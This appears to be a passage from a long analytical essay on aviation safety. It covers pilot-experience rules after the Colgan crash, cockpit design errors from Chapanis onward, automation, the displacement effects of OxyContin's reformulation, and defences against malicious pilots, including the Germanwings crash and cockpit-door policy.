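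The airline had reasons to worry about the captain. He had failed three FAA flight tests before Colgan hired him in 2005, and he disclosed only one of them on his application. He failed a company check in 2006 and a fourth FAA test in 2007, on his way to becoming a captain. Each time he took more training and passed. Colgan's electronic records had too little detail for the company or its FAA inspector to see the pattern. Several colleagues who had flown with him thought him competent, so the pattern was probably also hard to notice when flying with him.

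Both pilots were probably tired as well. The first officer, who had earned $15,800 the previous year, lived near Seattle and worked from Newark. She had travelled overnight on two cargo flights, arriving at 6:23 a.m. for a shift that began at 1:30 p.m. The captain had slept in the crew room at least once that week, and other staff saw him asleep there on the morning of the crash. The NTSB could not determine how much tiredness contributed, and its board members disagreed over whether to list it as a factor, as AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash* reported. Duty-time limits do little to prevent tiredness from commuting, because a pilot's journey to work counts as free time.

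The NTSB found that stall training had not prepared pilots for an unexpected stall, and that FAA standards for overseeing fast-growing airlines could not ensure that the airlines dealt with the problems of growth. A better airspeed display would also have helped the crew notice the danger, so even this accident involved the aircraft's design as well as its operation.

It also wanted airlines to review recorded data from routine flights, which can reveal bad habits before they cause an accident. But it noted a problem with making this compulsory. If airlines had to share the data with the FAA, the law at the time would not have guaranteed the confidentiality that these programmes depend on.

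### The 1,500-hour rule

Families of the victims lobbied Congress for stricter standards, and in August 2010 President Obama signed a law that covered pilot records, training and rest. Under its best-known requirement, which took effect in August 2013, first officers at airlines need an ATP certificate, which normally requires 1,500 flight hours. Previously they needed only a commercial certificate and could start with about 250 hours. The FAA accepts 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates of approved four-year aviation degrees and 1,250 for graduates of two-year ones. Pilots who qualify with reduced hours may serve as first officers but not as captains.

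Both Colgan pilots would have met the 1,500-hour requirement on the night of the crash, the captain with 3,379 hours and the first officer with 2,244. The rule would have delayed their hiring, since the captain reported 618 hours when he applied and the first officer had 1,470. But total hours don't show what conditions a pilot has flown in. The first officer had earned most of her hours as an instructor in Arizona, and only six of them in real instrument conditions, where a pilot can't fly by looking outside. On the cockpit recording, she says she had never seen icing conditions before she began flying for Colgan.

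The FAA also added requirements that more directly addressed what had gone wrong. Candidates for the ATP certificate must now take a course on stalls, icing and working in a crew, with 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators. First officers need a type rating, and new captains need 1,000 hours of airline experience. A separate rule, the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), requires airlines to train pilots in stall recovery and in monitoring each other, and to provide remedial training.

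### Whether the rule made flying safer

When the FAA introduced the hours requirement, it could not find a safety benefit. It estimated that requiring ATP certificates would cost $6.4 billion over twenty years, almost all of it due to the 1,500 hours, and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". It reasoned that every airline captain already had 1,500 hours, and so did the first officers in most accidents. By contrast, it expected the new course and type ratings to cost $313 million and produce $577 million in benefits.

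To estimate those benefits, FAA analysts examined 58 accidents from 2001 to 2010 and judged how likely the new rules would have been to prevent each one. Most scores were low or moderate. For three accidents, the analysts estimated that the rules would have reduced the risk by 75%, because the crew's performance largely explained the crash and neither pilot met the new minimum for their position. These three scores give some support to experience requirements, but they are judgements about the whole package of rules.

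The FAA valued preventing all 58 accidents at $839 million, or about $1.7 billion when doubled to match the twenty-year cost estimate. The exceptions for graduates, military pilots and younger pilots reduce the cost of the ATP requirement to about $4.1 billion. On the FAA's figures, the requirement's cost would therefore have exceeded its benefits even if it had prevented every one of these accidents.

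*Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents* examined 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010. Only two of the first officers had fewer than 1,500 hours, and investigators did not cite pilot performance as a cause in either case. This counts against the idea that inexperienced first officers were causing many crashes. To judge whether they were riskier per flight, we would also need to know how often such pilots flew.

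*A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012) describes an Australian study by Melanie Todd and Matthew Thomas that compared first officers by flying experience. Trained observers rode along on 287 ordinary airline flights and recorded whether pilots met standard criteria for a stable approach, such as the right speed and descent rate. First officers with 1,500 hours or fewer did as well as those with more. The less experienced group left the autopilot on longer, switching it off at 655 feet on average, compared with 1,168 feet for the more experienced group. Some crews with a less experienced first officer scored slightly lower on cooperation or monitoring.

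But these were normal flights at an airline that regularly tests its crews on these criteria, and captains may have kept the difficult flights for themselves. The Colgan crew needed to respond correctly to a sudden warning, which is a different skill. The researchers suggested simulator studies of abnormal situations.

Evidence from training is less favourable to the rule. In *Pilot Source Study 2015*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2017) compared regional airline pilots hired before and after the law. They concluded that the gap the law created between earning a certificate and starting at an airline had weakened the benefits of a pilot's education and earlier experience. A new pilot may spend that gap teaching beginners in small aircraft and get out of practice at airline flying. Some people thought the researchers had collected the data too soon, so Smith and colleagues gathered 9,776 more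 records from five regional airlines in 2018. Pilots with high university grades ranked first for success in initial training. Success in training is only an indirect measure of safety, though, because a pilot who needs an extra simulator session may still go on to fly well.

Supporters of the 1,500-hour rule point to the accident record. In *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, written for the Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, Perkinson (2026) counts nearly 1,100 deaths in American airline accidents in the twenty years before the law. He reports that the fatality rate fell by 99.8% between 2010 and 2024. The magazine Reason objects that the union seems to be comparing total deaths over periods of different length, and that many crashes had nothing to do with pilot error. It also points out that there were no airline deaths in the two years before the Colgan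 crash, under the old rules.

The comparison has other problems. The hours requirement didn't take effect until 2013, so it can't explain the first three safe years. The same law also brought better training, better records and stricter rest rules, any of which might have caused the fall in deaths. And a few crashes dominate the totals. The collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, and including it would make the fall noticeably smaller, though it isn't evidence about the effect of first officers' flying hours.

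The dispute also involves money. Regional airlines want a larger supply of pilots, and a limit on supply strengthens the union's position in pay negotiations. Republic Airways asked in 2022 to hire graduates of its own academy at 750 hours, and the FAA refused. Bryan Bedford, who used to run Republic, now heads the FAA and told the Senate in December 2025 that he supports the rule in conjunction with structured training. The Air Current, an aviation news service, suggests that the shortage of pilots may have helped safety a little by making it easier for pilots to resist commercial pressure. That is plausible for a pilot in the position of the Colgan first officer, who told the captain before take-off that calling in sick would mean paying for a hotel. But restricting the supply of pilots would be a very indirect way to help them resist that pressure.

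On balance, the evidence for the training requirements is better than the evidence for the number of hours. The training requirements address specific failures that investigators found, while the case for 1,500 hours rests mostly on a before-and-after comparison that can't separate the effect of the hours from the effects of other changes. The hours requirement may still have a small benefit, which would be hard to detect statistically because fatal airline accidents are now so rare.

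### Airlines and private flying

Private pilots face much lighter operator rules than airlines do, so comparing accident rates might help show the value of those rules. The difference is large. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* gives a fatal accident rate of zero for major scheduled airlines in 2024, against 0.721 per 100,000 flight hours for general aviation, in which 300 people died on board. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a slightly lower general aviation rate of 0.68 for the fiscal year, down from 0.95 in 2019.

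*General aviation* means all civil flying other than airline, commuter and charter operations. Most of it is private, but it also includes flying lessons and crop-dusting. The published rates leave out intentional acts such as suicide and sabotage, according to the NTSB's *Statistical Reviews*.

American airlines can go a year without a fatal accident and still have some risk of one. But they fly close to 20 million hours a year, so even one fatal accident every year would be a rate of only about 0.005 per 100,000 hours. General aviation's rate is about 140 times that.

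Operator rules must explain some of this. A private pilot may fly with 40 hours' experience and needs only a review with an instructor every two years. Nobody limits the pilot's working day, and usually there is no second pilot to notice a mistake. But much else differs too:

- *Aircraft.* An airliner has at least two engines and has to survive the failure of any single component. Many private aircraft have one piston engine and few automatic warnings.
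- *Weather.* Airliners cruise above most bad weather and have equipment to remove ice. Small aircraft often fly through the weather and may have no protection against ice at all.
- *Missions.* Private pilots use short runways without control towers, and their flights are short, so each hour in the air includes more take-offs and landings, when many accidents happen.

A rough calculation suggests that operator rules can't explain the whole gap. Suppose pilot error causes three quarters of fatal accidents in general aviation, and airline-style rules would prevent all of them. The rate would fall from 0.7 to about 0.18, which is still about 35 times the airline rate. To close the gap, the rules would have to prevent more than 99% of fatal accidents.

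Crop-dusting suggests that the type of flying affects safety, not just the pilot's qualifications. The NAAA's *FAA 2024 General Aviation Activity Surveys Released*, from the industry's trade association, reports 13 fatal accidents in about 949,000 hours, or 1.37 per 100,000 hours. That is twice the rate for general aviation as a whole, although the pilots are mostly professionals with commercial certificates. They fly a few metres above the ground, among trees and power lines, and better licensing doesn't remove those hazards.

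Still, operator rules account for part of the difference in weather and missions. An airline captain can't leave until a dispatcher on the ground agrees that the flight is safe, while a private pilot who wants to get home can decide alone to fly into a storm. A fairer test would compare the same model of aircraft under strict and lighter rules. SkyWest, a regional airline, has created something close to this with a subsidiary that flies 30-seat regional jets under the commuter and charter rules, which don't require first officers to have 1,500 hours. But accidents are so rare that this comparison could take decades to produce an answer.

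## Designs that make error or misuse easy

Some mistakes persist even among pilots who are well trained and paying attention. During the Second World War, for example, American military crews kept raising their aircraft's wheels after landing safely.

### Chapanis and the look-alike controls

*The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997) gives one of the fuller accounts of crews confusing the wheel and flap controls. In 1943 the army asked Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at its Wright Field laboratory in Ohio, why crews of P-47, B-17 and B-25 aircraft so often retracted the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps. Flaps are surfaces that extend from the wing to give more lift at low speed, and crews retract them after landing. Chapanis saw that the two controls sat side by side, usually as identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47, a transport aircraft,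 the controls were further apart and worked differently, and its copilots never made this mistake.

Chapanis could not move the controls apart on existing aircraft because of manufacturing constraints, according to UX Magazine's *Pilot Error, Chapanis and the Shape of Things to Come*. Instead he had a small rubber-tired wheel fixed to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control so that pilots could tell them apart by touch, a technique called *shape coding*.

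Popular versions of the story are less accurate. The forum essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* tentatively identifies the aircraft as the B-52, which did not fly until 1952, and says pilots retracted the wheels as they came in to land. The Association for Psychological Science's *Alphonse Chapanis* also describes B-17s crashing on landing, but in Roscoe's account the aircraft had already landed.

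Nobody seems to have measured how much the little wheels helped, so claims that they fixed the problem also need some caution. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified aircraft stopped making the mistake, and Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, writes that the confusion was "virtually eliminated", but neither gives the number of accidents before or after. Roscoe was writing half a century later, largely from his own recollections and letters from colleagues. The comparison with the C-47 is a good reason to blame the cockpit, although transport and bomber crews may have differed in other ways.

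### The 460 errors

In 1947, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied such mistakes more systematically at the same laboratory, using interviews and written reports to analyse 460 errors that pilots had made in operating controls. They rejected the usual division of labour, in which engineers dealt with mechanical failures and the people in charge of selection and training dealt with pilots' errors. They started from the view that many accidents result directly from how equipment is designed and where it is placed in the cockpit.

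Fitts and Jones collected accounts of 270 errors in reading instruments for their companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). They asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or had watched someone else make. They accepted only factual, first-hand accounts and kept them anonymous, which gave pilots less reason to hide embarrassing mistakes.

A newspaper article from the period, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, summarises an air force study that it does not name but that closely resembles the study of the 460 control errors. It gives these proportions:

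| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Substitution: operating the wrong control | Half |
| Adjustment: moving a control too far, too little or too slowly | Nearly a fifth |
| Forgetting to do something | Nearly a fifth |
| Moving a control the wrong way or by accident, or being unable to reach it | The rest |

The most common errors, about a fifth of the total, involved the handles that control engine power. Pilots had to move these handles in a fixed order, but few aircraft had them arranged in that order. The next most common error, one in eight, was confusing the flap control with the wheel control. The mistake that Chapanis investigated was therefore still common after the war, even if his modification had helped on the aircraft that received it.

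The most common instrument error was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which accounted for 36 of the 270 cases. Pilots had to combine the positions of several pointers to read it, as with the hands of a clock. A mistake of 1,000 feet can put an aircraft into a hillside.

Fitts and Jones found that practically all pilots sometimes made errors with the controls, "regardless of experience or skill". If only weak pilots had made these errors, the air force could have addressed them through selection and training. Fitts and Jones concluded that better design could substantially reduce the errors and therefore accidents.

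Their evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They collected remembered errors, so they could not calculate how often each type occurred per flight, and they missed errors that went unnoticed or left no survivors. They also did not compare accident rates before and after a redesign. Their categories proved useful outside the air force. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied them to aviation, cars and computers, and found that the categories for control errors carried over better than those for instrument errors.

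Cockpits also had to be consistent with one another, because pilots move between aircraft types. Time's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes a Pan American Constellation taxiing at Shannon, in Ireland, after a routine landing. The pilot called for flaps up. The copilot, who had flown many hours in DC-4s, reached for the lever beside his seat, but the Constellation had its wheel lever where the DC-4 had its flap lever. The aircraft dropped seven feet onto the runway and was beyond repair, although nobody was hurt. Standard cockpits would have made the mistake less likely. A safety lock should have made it harmless by keeping the wheels down on the ground, but the lock failed.

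### How the findings entered the regulations

The U.S. Code of Federal Regulations' *Cockpit control knob shape* requires the knobs in airliners to match the general shapes in an official drawing, though not the exact sizes or proportions. This rule, section 25.781, dates from 1964. Other rules cover the position of controls. An older European one, the Joint Aviation Authorities' *JAR 25.777*, required the flap control to be behind the throttles and an adequate distance behind the landing gear control. It also covered crew members from 5 feet 2 inches to 6 feet 3 inches tall, strapped into their seats, which addresses the problem of pilots who could not reach a control.

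Rules like these are easy to check, and they help a pilot who changes from one aircraft type to another. But they only prevent confusions that someone has already discovered. A rule about knobs, for example, doesn't stop a pilot from picking the wrong item from a menu on a screen.

Section 25.1302 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, is broader. The FAA adopted it in 2013, and it covers the equipment that the crew uses from their seats. The manufacturer must show that qualified, trained crews can safely do every task the equipment is for. Information must be clear, and controls must be usable in the time available. The equipment must behave predictably, allow the crew to intervene and, "to the extent practicable", help them manage the kinds of error reasonably expected in service.

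The last requirement does not cover errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand, malicious acts, reckless acts that show a substantial disregard for safety, or acts under threat of violence. The rule is therefore about honest mistakes and does not require the manufacturer to plan for a pilot who means to crash.

The rule probably did not change cockpits much when it took effect. The Department of Transportation wrote in its summary that the rule would remove differences between American and European requirements "without affecting current industry design practices". The rule's main value may be that it gives the FAA grounds to reject confusing designs in future.

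### Showing compliance

The FAA's guidance on the rule (2013) has two aims: to minimise errors that the design causes, and to help crews detect and manage the errors that still occur. Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace a row of fuel-pump switches with buttons on a touchscreen. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. It lists what the crew must do with the pumps, in normal flight and after a failure, and what they need to know to do it.
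2. It agrees with the FAA on how much evidence to provide. A switch much like one already in service may need only a written comparison. A touchscreen needs more, because it is newer, more complex and more closely connected to other systems.
3. It predicts the likely errors. A pilot might touch the neighbouring button in turbulence, or turn a pump off and forget to turn it on again.
4. It finds an answer to each error. The screen could ask for confirmation, or show a message while the pump is off. The software could refuse to turn off the last working pump.
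5. It has pilots use the system in a mock-up, a simulator and finally an aircraft, and corrects what confuses them.

Section 25.1302 sets no numerical limit on pilot error comparable to the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures. The chance that a pilot will press the wrong button is hard to measure because it depends on tiredness, workload and what else is happening. The FAA therefore has to judge whether the tests were realistic. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS, for example, was unrealistic.

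### Whether better design prevents accidents

Shape coding has not ended the confusion between flaps and wheels. In July 2018 the first officer of a Bombardier Dash 8-400, the same model as the Colgan aircraft, raised the flaps instead of the wheels after take-off. AIN (2026) reports that investigators thought the mistake might have happened because crews expect to do both at that stage of flight. The crew had used normal rather than reduced power, and the aircraft's performance masked the effects of the error.

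Airbus acknowledges in its safety magazine that similar cases occur even though the wheel lever is on the main instrument panel and the flap lever is on the pedestal between the seats. It explains that a pilot can carry out a practised action without consciously controlling it. A distinctive knob helps a pilot who is feeling for the right lever, but it helps much less when the hand has moved out of habit. The aircraft then needs a lock, a warning or enough spare performance to survive the error.

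Warnings of high ground are probably the clearest success. For decades, crews flew working aircraft into mountains because they had lost track of their position or height. In December 1974 a TWA flight struck a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, and the FAA then required large airliners to carry a *ground proximity warning system*. It measures the height above the ground directly below and sounds an alarm if the aircraft gets too close. Such crashes soon became rare among large American airliners. The equipment explains much of the improvement, but controllers also gained low-altitude alarms at around the same time.

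The early system could not look ahead, so it gave little warning of a steep slope. In December 1995 the alarm on an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, sounded about twelve seconds before impact. The crew applied full power and pulled up, but the speedbrakes, panels on the wing that reduce lift and increase drag, were still extended from the descent. The crash killed 159 people. Newer systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the crew much earlier. The FAA made them compulsory on airliners in the early 2000s.

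*Flight-envelope protection* goes further than a warning. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers that normally keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed, bank and angle of attack. If a frightened pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose only as far as they can without stalling the wing. With working envelope protection, the Colgan captain would not have stalled the wing by pulling back on the controls.

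Airbus publishes accident rates for four generations of jets. The third brought electronic displays and better navigation computers, which helped crews know where they were, and the fourth brought envelope protection. In recent editions, the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control is more than three quarters lower in the fourth generation than in the third. Envelope protection should prevent this type of accident, so the figure is better evidence that it works than a fall in accidents of all types would be.

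Still, some of the difference must have other causes. Newer aircraft more often belong to wealthy airlines with good training and maintenance, and more often use well-equipped airports. They also have more reliable engines and better weather radar. Fatal accidents are also so rare that one or two can noticeably change a generation's rate.

Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison. All the airliners it now sells are fourth-generation, while it classes Boeing's best-selling 737, including the MAX, as third-generation. The two MAX crashes therefore count against the older generation, although the aircraft were almost new and the software behind the crashes was a recent addition. A fairer comparison would be between similar airlines flying similar routes with and without envelope protection. I suspect much of the advantage would remain, but we can't tell how much from the published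 rates.

### What automation costs

Automation can also cause new kinds of accident, as MCAS did. Sometimes it does less than the crew expects. In July 2013 the pilots of an Asiana Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco believed that the automatic throttle would maintain their speed. But an earlier selection had left it in a mode that did not do so, and the aircraft slowed until it hit a seawall short of the runway. Three people died. The NTSB blamed the crew's handling of the approach but also cited the complexity of the automatic systems and Boeing's inadequate description of them.

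Protection can also disappear when the crew most needs it. In June 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the protection against stalling stopped working. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning made matters worse because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall.

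Pilots who rarely fly by hand may also lose the ability to do it well. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots' control of the aircraft was slightly rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. The sample was small, but the result suggests that pilots need to practise more than handling the controls.

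Envelope protection still makes aircraft safer, because it works on every flight except the rare ones in which a failure disables it. But a safer design can create a new training requirement for the airline.

### Deliberate misuse

A better lever helps prevent a pilot from raising the wheels by mistake, which is what the pilot already wants. Someone who misuses a product on purpose, however, will look for a way around any safeguard in the design. A commenter on the forum essay about product liability says that protecting against mistakes is often worthwhile because one design change can spare thousands of users from having to be constantly careful.

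Makers still try to obstruct deliberate misuse. Drone companies, for example, program their aircraft to stay out of restricted airspace. Courts can also hold a maker liable for ignoring misuse that it should have foreseen. The painkiller OxyContin is an unusually well-studied example of what can happen when a maker tries to obstruct misuse. The people who misused it deliberately defeated its design, but they mostly harmed themselves rather than others, so it isn't a case of malice.

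OxyContin is a tablet that releases oxycodone, an opioid, over about twelve hours. People who crushed the original tablet could get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was much harder to crush and formed a gel in water. Patients could still swallow the new tablet as before.

*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared American states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. The new tablet should have had the largest effect where misuse had been highest. Suppose that heroin deaths rose by five per 100,000 people in a state with high misuse and by two in a state with low misuse (invented figures). A nationwide cause, such as cheaper heroin, could explain a rise of two in both states. The extra three would be the estimated effect of the new tablet, provided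 nothing else affected heroin deaths in the first state alone.

They found that the new design reduced OxyContin misuse, with larger drops in states where misuse had been common. But heroin deaths also rose more in those states, starting soon after the design changed. They calculated that the new design could explain as much as 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010, and found little evidence that it reduced overdose deaths overall.

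Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied more on timing, using statistical tests to find the month in which each trend changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. Heroin deaths rose more in places where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that for each death the new tablet prevented, heroin caused another.

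Other changes at about the same time could also have pushed people towards heroin. Florida, for example, began to close clinics that sold opioid prescriptions freely. But a gradual crackdown does not easily explain the sudden change in the month after the reformulation, and the comparison between states accounts for causes that affected the whole country. Neither method is conclusive alone, but they have different weaknesses and reach similar results.

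The new tablet's effects also appear harmful over a longer period. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) found that states with more misuse before 2010 went on to have larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and other illegal drugs, and in overdose deaths overall. They argue that the move to heroin helped illegal markets to grow. The longer period matters because the other studies may mostly capture people who were already dependent, and so could miss later benefits if the tablet kept others from starting.

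### When a harder-to-misuse design displaces harm

The new tablet failed to reduce deaths because its users still wanted an opioid and could buy a more dangerous one. Displacement depends on both conditions, so it is not inevitable.

Steering locks on cars are a useful comparison. *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) found that car theft fell sharply in West Germany after the government required locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s. Britain required much the same lock from 1971, but only on new cars. Thefts of new cars fell there too, but thieves turned to the millions of older cars without locks, and total thefts changed little.

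A regulator therefore needs to know what else a would-be misuser can get, how dangerous it is, and whether the same requirement can cover it. The regulator should also measure total harm, not only harm from the redesigned product, because the 2010 reformulation of OxyContin counts as a success if one looks only at misuse of OxyContin.

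## Malicious operators: what vetting can stop and what design can stop

Most of the safeguards described so far address accidents, but some pilots and hijackers cause disasters deliberately.

### Why an attack is not like a failure

Two independent sensors protect an aircraft because they will almost never fail in the same hour, but a saboteur can damage both. The risk then depends on whether anyone wants to do so and can get near the aircraft, which the calculated figure of one in ten billion does not measure.

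Attackers also choose when to act. Suppose a guard leaves a gate unattended for 1% of the day. Someone who arrives at a random time will find it unattended one time in a hundred, but a thief who has watched the gate can arrive when the guard is away.

Medical standards for pilots show how this can spoil a real calculation. Under the "1% rule", a pilot may fly if the chance of sudden incapacity is no more than about 1% a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. The usual justification is that incapacity is dangerous only in the critical tenth of a flight, around take-off and landing, and that even then the other pilot fails to take over only about once in a hundred times:

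10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

This is the familiar limit of one in a billion. But a pilot who wants to crash can act at any point in the flight, and can wait until nobody is there to take over. The *Final Report* (2016) on the Germanwings crash by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded that the limit for mental disorders that might lead to a deliberate crash should be at least a hundred times stricter, or 0.01% a year. If the critical tenth is also dropped from the calculation, the limit becomes a thousand times stricter than the original. The BEA admitted that even its 0.01% target might be difficult to reach.

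Finally, attackers and their victims both learn from earlier attacks. Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), point out that most hijackings before September 11, 2001 ended peacefully or with few deaths, so airlines trained crews not to resist. The hijackers that day relied on this. Passengers on the fourth aircraft heard what had happened to the others and fought back the same morning. Earlier hijackings were therefore a poor guide to September 11, which may itself be a poor guide to later attacks.

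### Three kinds of defence

- *Keeping the person out.* Background checks, medical examinations, passenger screening and locked doors all try to keep dangerous people away from the controls.
- *Limiting what the system will do for anyone.* A drone that refuses to enter the airspace around an airport does so whoever is flying it. Nobody has to identify the malicious user, but honest users face the same limit.
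- *Limiting the damage.* International design standards for airliners cover fire suppression, systems that keep working after an explosion, and a place on board where a bomb would do the least harm. The FAA added similar requirements in 2008.

Airlines rely mostly on keeping attackers off planes. Stewart and Mueller list twenty layers of security that the US government uses to protect air travel, fourteen of which apply before passengers board.

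Limiting what an airliner will do is much harder, because it has to be able to fly towards the ground to land. Engineers could build a system that takes control from a pilot who seems about to hit a mountain, but it would have to be right about the terrain, the aircraft's position and any emergency the pilot might be dealing with. Software that overruled the crew because of a false reading contributed to the MAX crashes.

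### The cockpit door

On September 11, 2001, nineteen hijackers took over four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Airliners had lockable cockpit doors, but the doors weren't built to withstand an attack, and FAA rules required flight attendants to carry keys. That November, Congress ordered the FAA to require stronger doors that stayed locked in flight, and to take the keys away from flight attendants.

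The FAA first allowed and then required airlines to fit simple internal locks to cockpit doors as a stopgap. The FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) set the permanent standard, creating section 25.795 of the regulations. The new doors had to resist bullets, shrapnel and blows 50 percent stronger than those in the top grade of an existing American standard for secure doors. Airlines had until April 9, 2003 to install them. The current text, in LegalFix's *§ 25.795*, also requires the walls and any other accessible boundary around the cockpit to resist forced entry. International standards also came to require reinforced doors on large passenger aircraft.

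The FAA warned that a stronger cockpit door could be catastrophic if the pilots passed out and the cabin crew had no way to reach them. It therefore required an emergency way in for flight attendants. It also suggested that an attendant could occupy a cockpit seat whenever a pilot left.

However, a hijacker could also use the emergency entry by threatening a flight attendant, so cockpit doors are usually designed to let the person inside refuse entry. The FAA's original guidance on the doors defined an intruder as someone without the authority of the pilot in command. This works as long as the pilot in command is in the cockpit or has left someone trustworthy there.

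There was already evidence that pilots could be the threat. The BEA looked for earlier cases and found five fatal crashes between 1982 and 1999, which killed 390 people. In each, a pilot had acted deliberately or while mentally ill, or investigators could not rule out a deliberate act. According to the BEA, the people who wrote the door rules saw terrorism as a greater danger than pilot suicide and did not fully consider a threat from inside the cockpit.

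### Germanwings flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. Soon after it reached cruising altitude, the captain left the cockpit. About half a minute later the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend.

The descent lasted ten minutes. The captain had been out of the cockpit for about four minutes when someone first used the buzzer to ask for entry. Calls on the intercom followed, then knocking, then violent blows on the door. Civil controllers called the aircraft eleven times and French air defence three times, but the co-pilot didn't respond to anyone. The ground proximity alarm sounded for the last 25 seconds, but it can only help if the pilot wants to avoid the ground. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, and everyone on board died.

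The BEA found no fault in the aircraft that could have contributed to the crash. The cockpit door was designed to keep attackers out and worked as intended, so the captain could not get in.

This had happened before, in November 2013, when the co-pilot of a Mozambican airliner went to the toilet and the captain, alone in the cockpit, selected a series of descents. The recorder picked up repeated knocking and calls from someone trying to get in. The aircraft crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people.

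But the same kind of lock can work in the passengers' favour. In March 2012 the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York began to talk incoherently about religion and told his first officer that they weren't going to Las Vegas. He then left for the toilet, and the first officer brought in an off-duty captain who was on board to help. When the first captain tried to get back in with his code, passengers restrained him, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas. If a captain could always open the door from outside, the first officer might have had to fight him for the controls.

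So the lock lets whoever is inside keep everyone else out, and designers can't know in advance which side of the door the dangerous person will be on. As the BEA wrote, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It considered three changes: fingerprint access for the crew, a key that a pilot takes when leaving the cockpit, and moving the door back so that the toilet is on the cockpit side. It judged that each would either weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit, and recommended no change to the doors.

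That judgement is reasonable for the door, but it meant that protection against a malicious pilot had to come mainly from vetting.

### What the doctors knew

The co-pilot had suffered a severe depression in 2008 and 2009, during his training. His medical certificate carried a note that it would become invalid if he relapsed. The examiners who renewed it each year knew this, but no regulation required them to send him to a psychiatrist, and they saw no sign of illness when they interviewed him.

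He fell ill again in December 2014, five months after his last examination. He saw several doctors, and a psychiatrist prescribed antidepressants. Two weeks before the crash, one doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. The doctors signed him off work, but he didn't give his employer all the certificates. In three months he had six documented periods of sickness and flew on 35 days. None of his colleagues reported a concern.

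European rules depend on pilots to report that they are unfit. The BEA gave three likely reasons why this one didn't:

- His illness had probably impaired his judgement.
- He stood to lose a career he had wanted for years.
- His insurance would have paid about €60,000, roughly what his training had cost him, but nothing for lost income.

The doctors could have told the authorities, but under German law, doctors who break confidentiality face up to a year in prison. The law makes a general exception for averting an imminent danger but doesn't define when a sick pilot counts as one. Doctors who answered a BEA survey said unclear terms like this make them wait until the threat is obvious. In Canada, Israel and Norway, doctors must report a pilot who may be a danger.

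The BEA made eleven recommendations. According to The Regulatory Review, they included rules requiring doctors to disclose patient information when public safety may be at risk, and medical follow-up for pilots with a history of mental illness. But a pilot who expects to be reported may avoid doctors altogether. The BEA therefore also wanted to make it less risky for pilots to be honest, through better insurance, confidential support from other pilots and permission to fly on some antidepressants under supervision, which Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already allowed. It warned that adopting only some of these measures could do more harm than good.

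This is similar to the reasoning behind NASA's reporting scheme for pilots' mistakes, but it is less reliable here because psychotic symptoms, unlike a misread altimeter, may leave someone unable to judge that a report is worth sending.

Giving every pilot a thorough psychiatric examination wouldn't help much either. Suppose one pilot in 100,000 is dangerous, and a test identifies 99% of dangerous pilots while wrongly flagging 1% of the others (these figures are invented, and optimistic about the test's accuracy). Screening 100,000 pilots would ground about 1,000 people who are fit to fly to find one who isn't. Most of the specialists the BEA consulted thought such screening would be unproductive, partly because severe psychosis is rare and unpredictable and partly because patients can hide it. Psychiatrists' time would be better spent on closer follow-up of pilots who have already been seriously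 mentally ill, since dangerous pilots are probably more common in that group, which included the Germanwings co-pilot.

### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, EASA advised airlines to keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant comes in. The attendant can open the door, and having another person there may deter a suicidal pilot. Airlines in many countries already did this.

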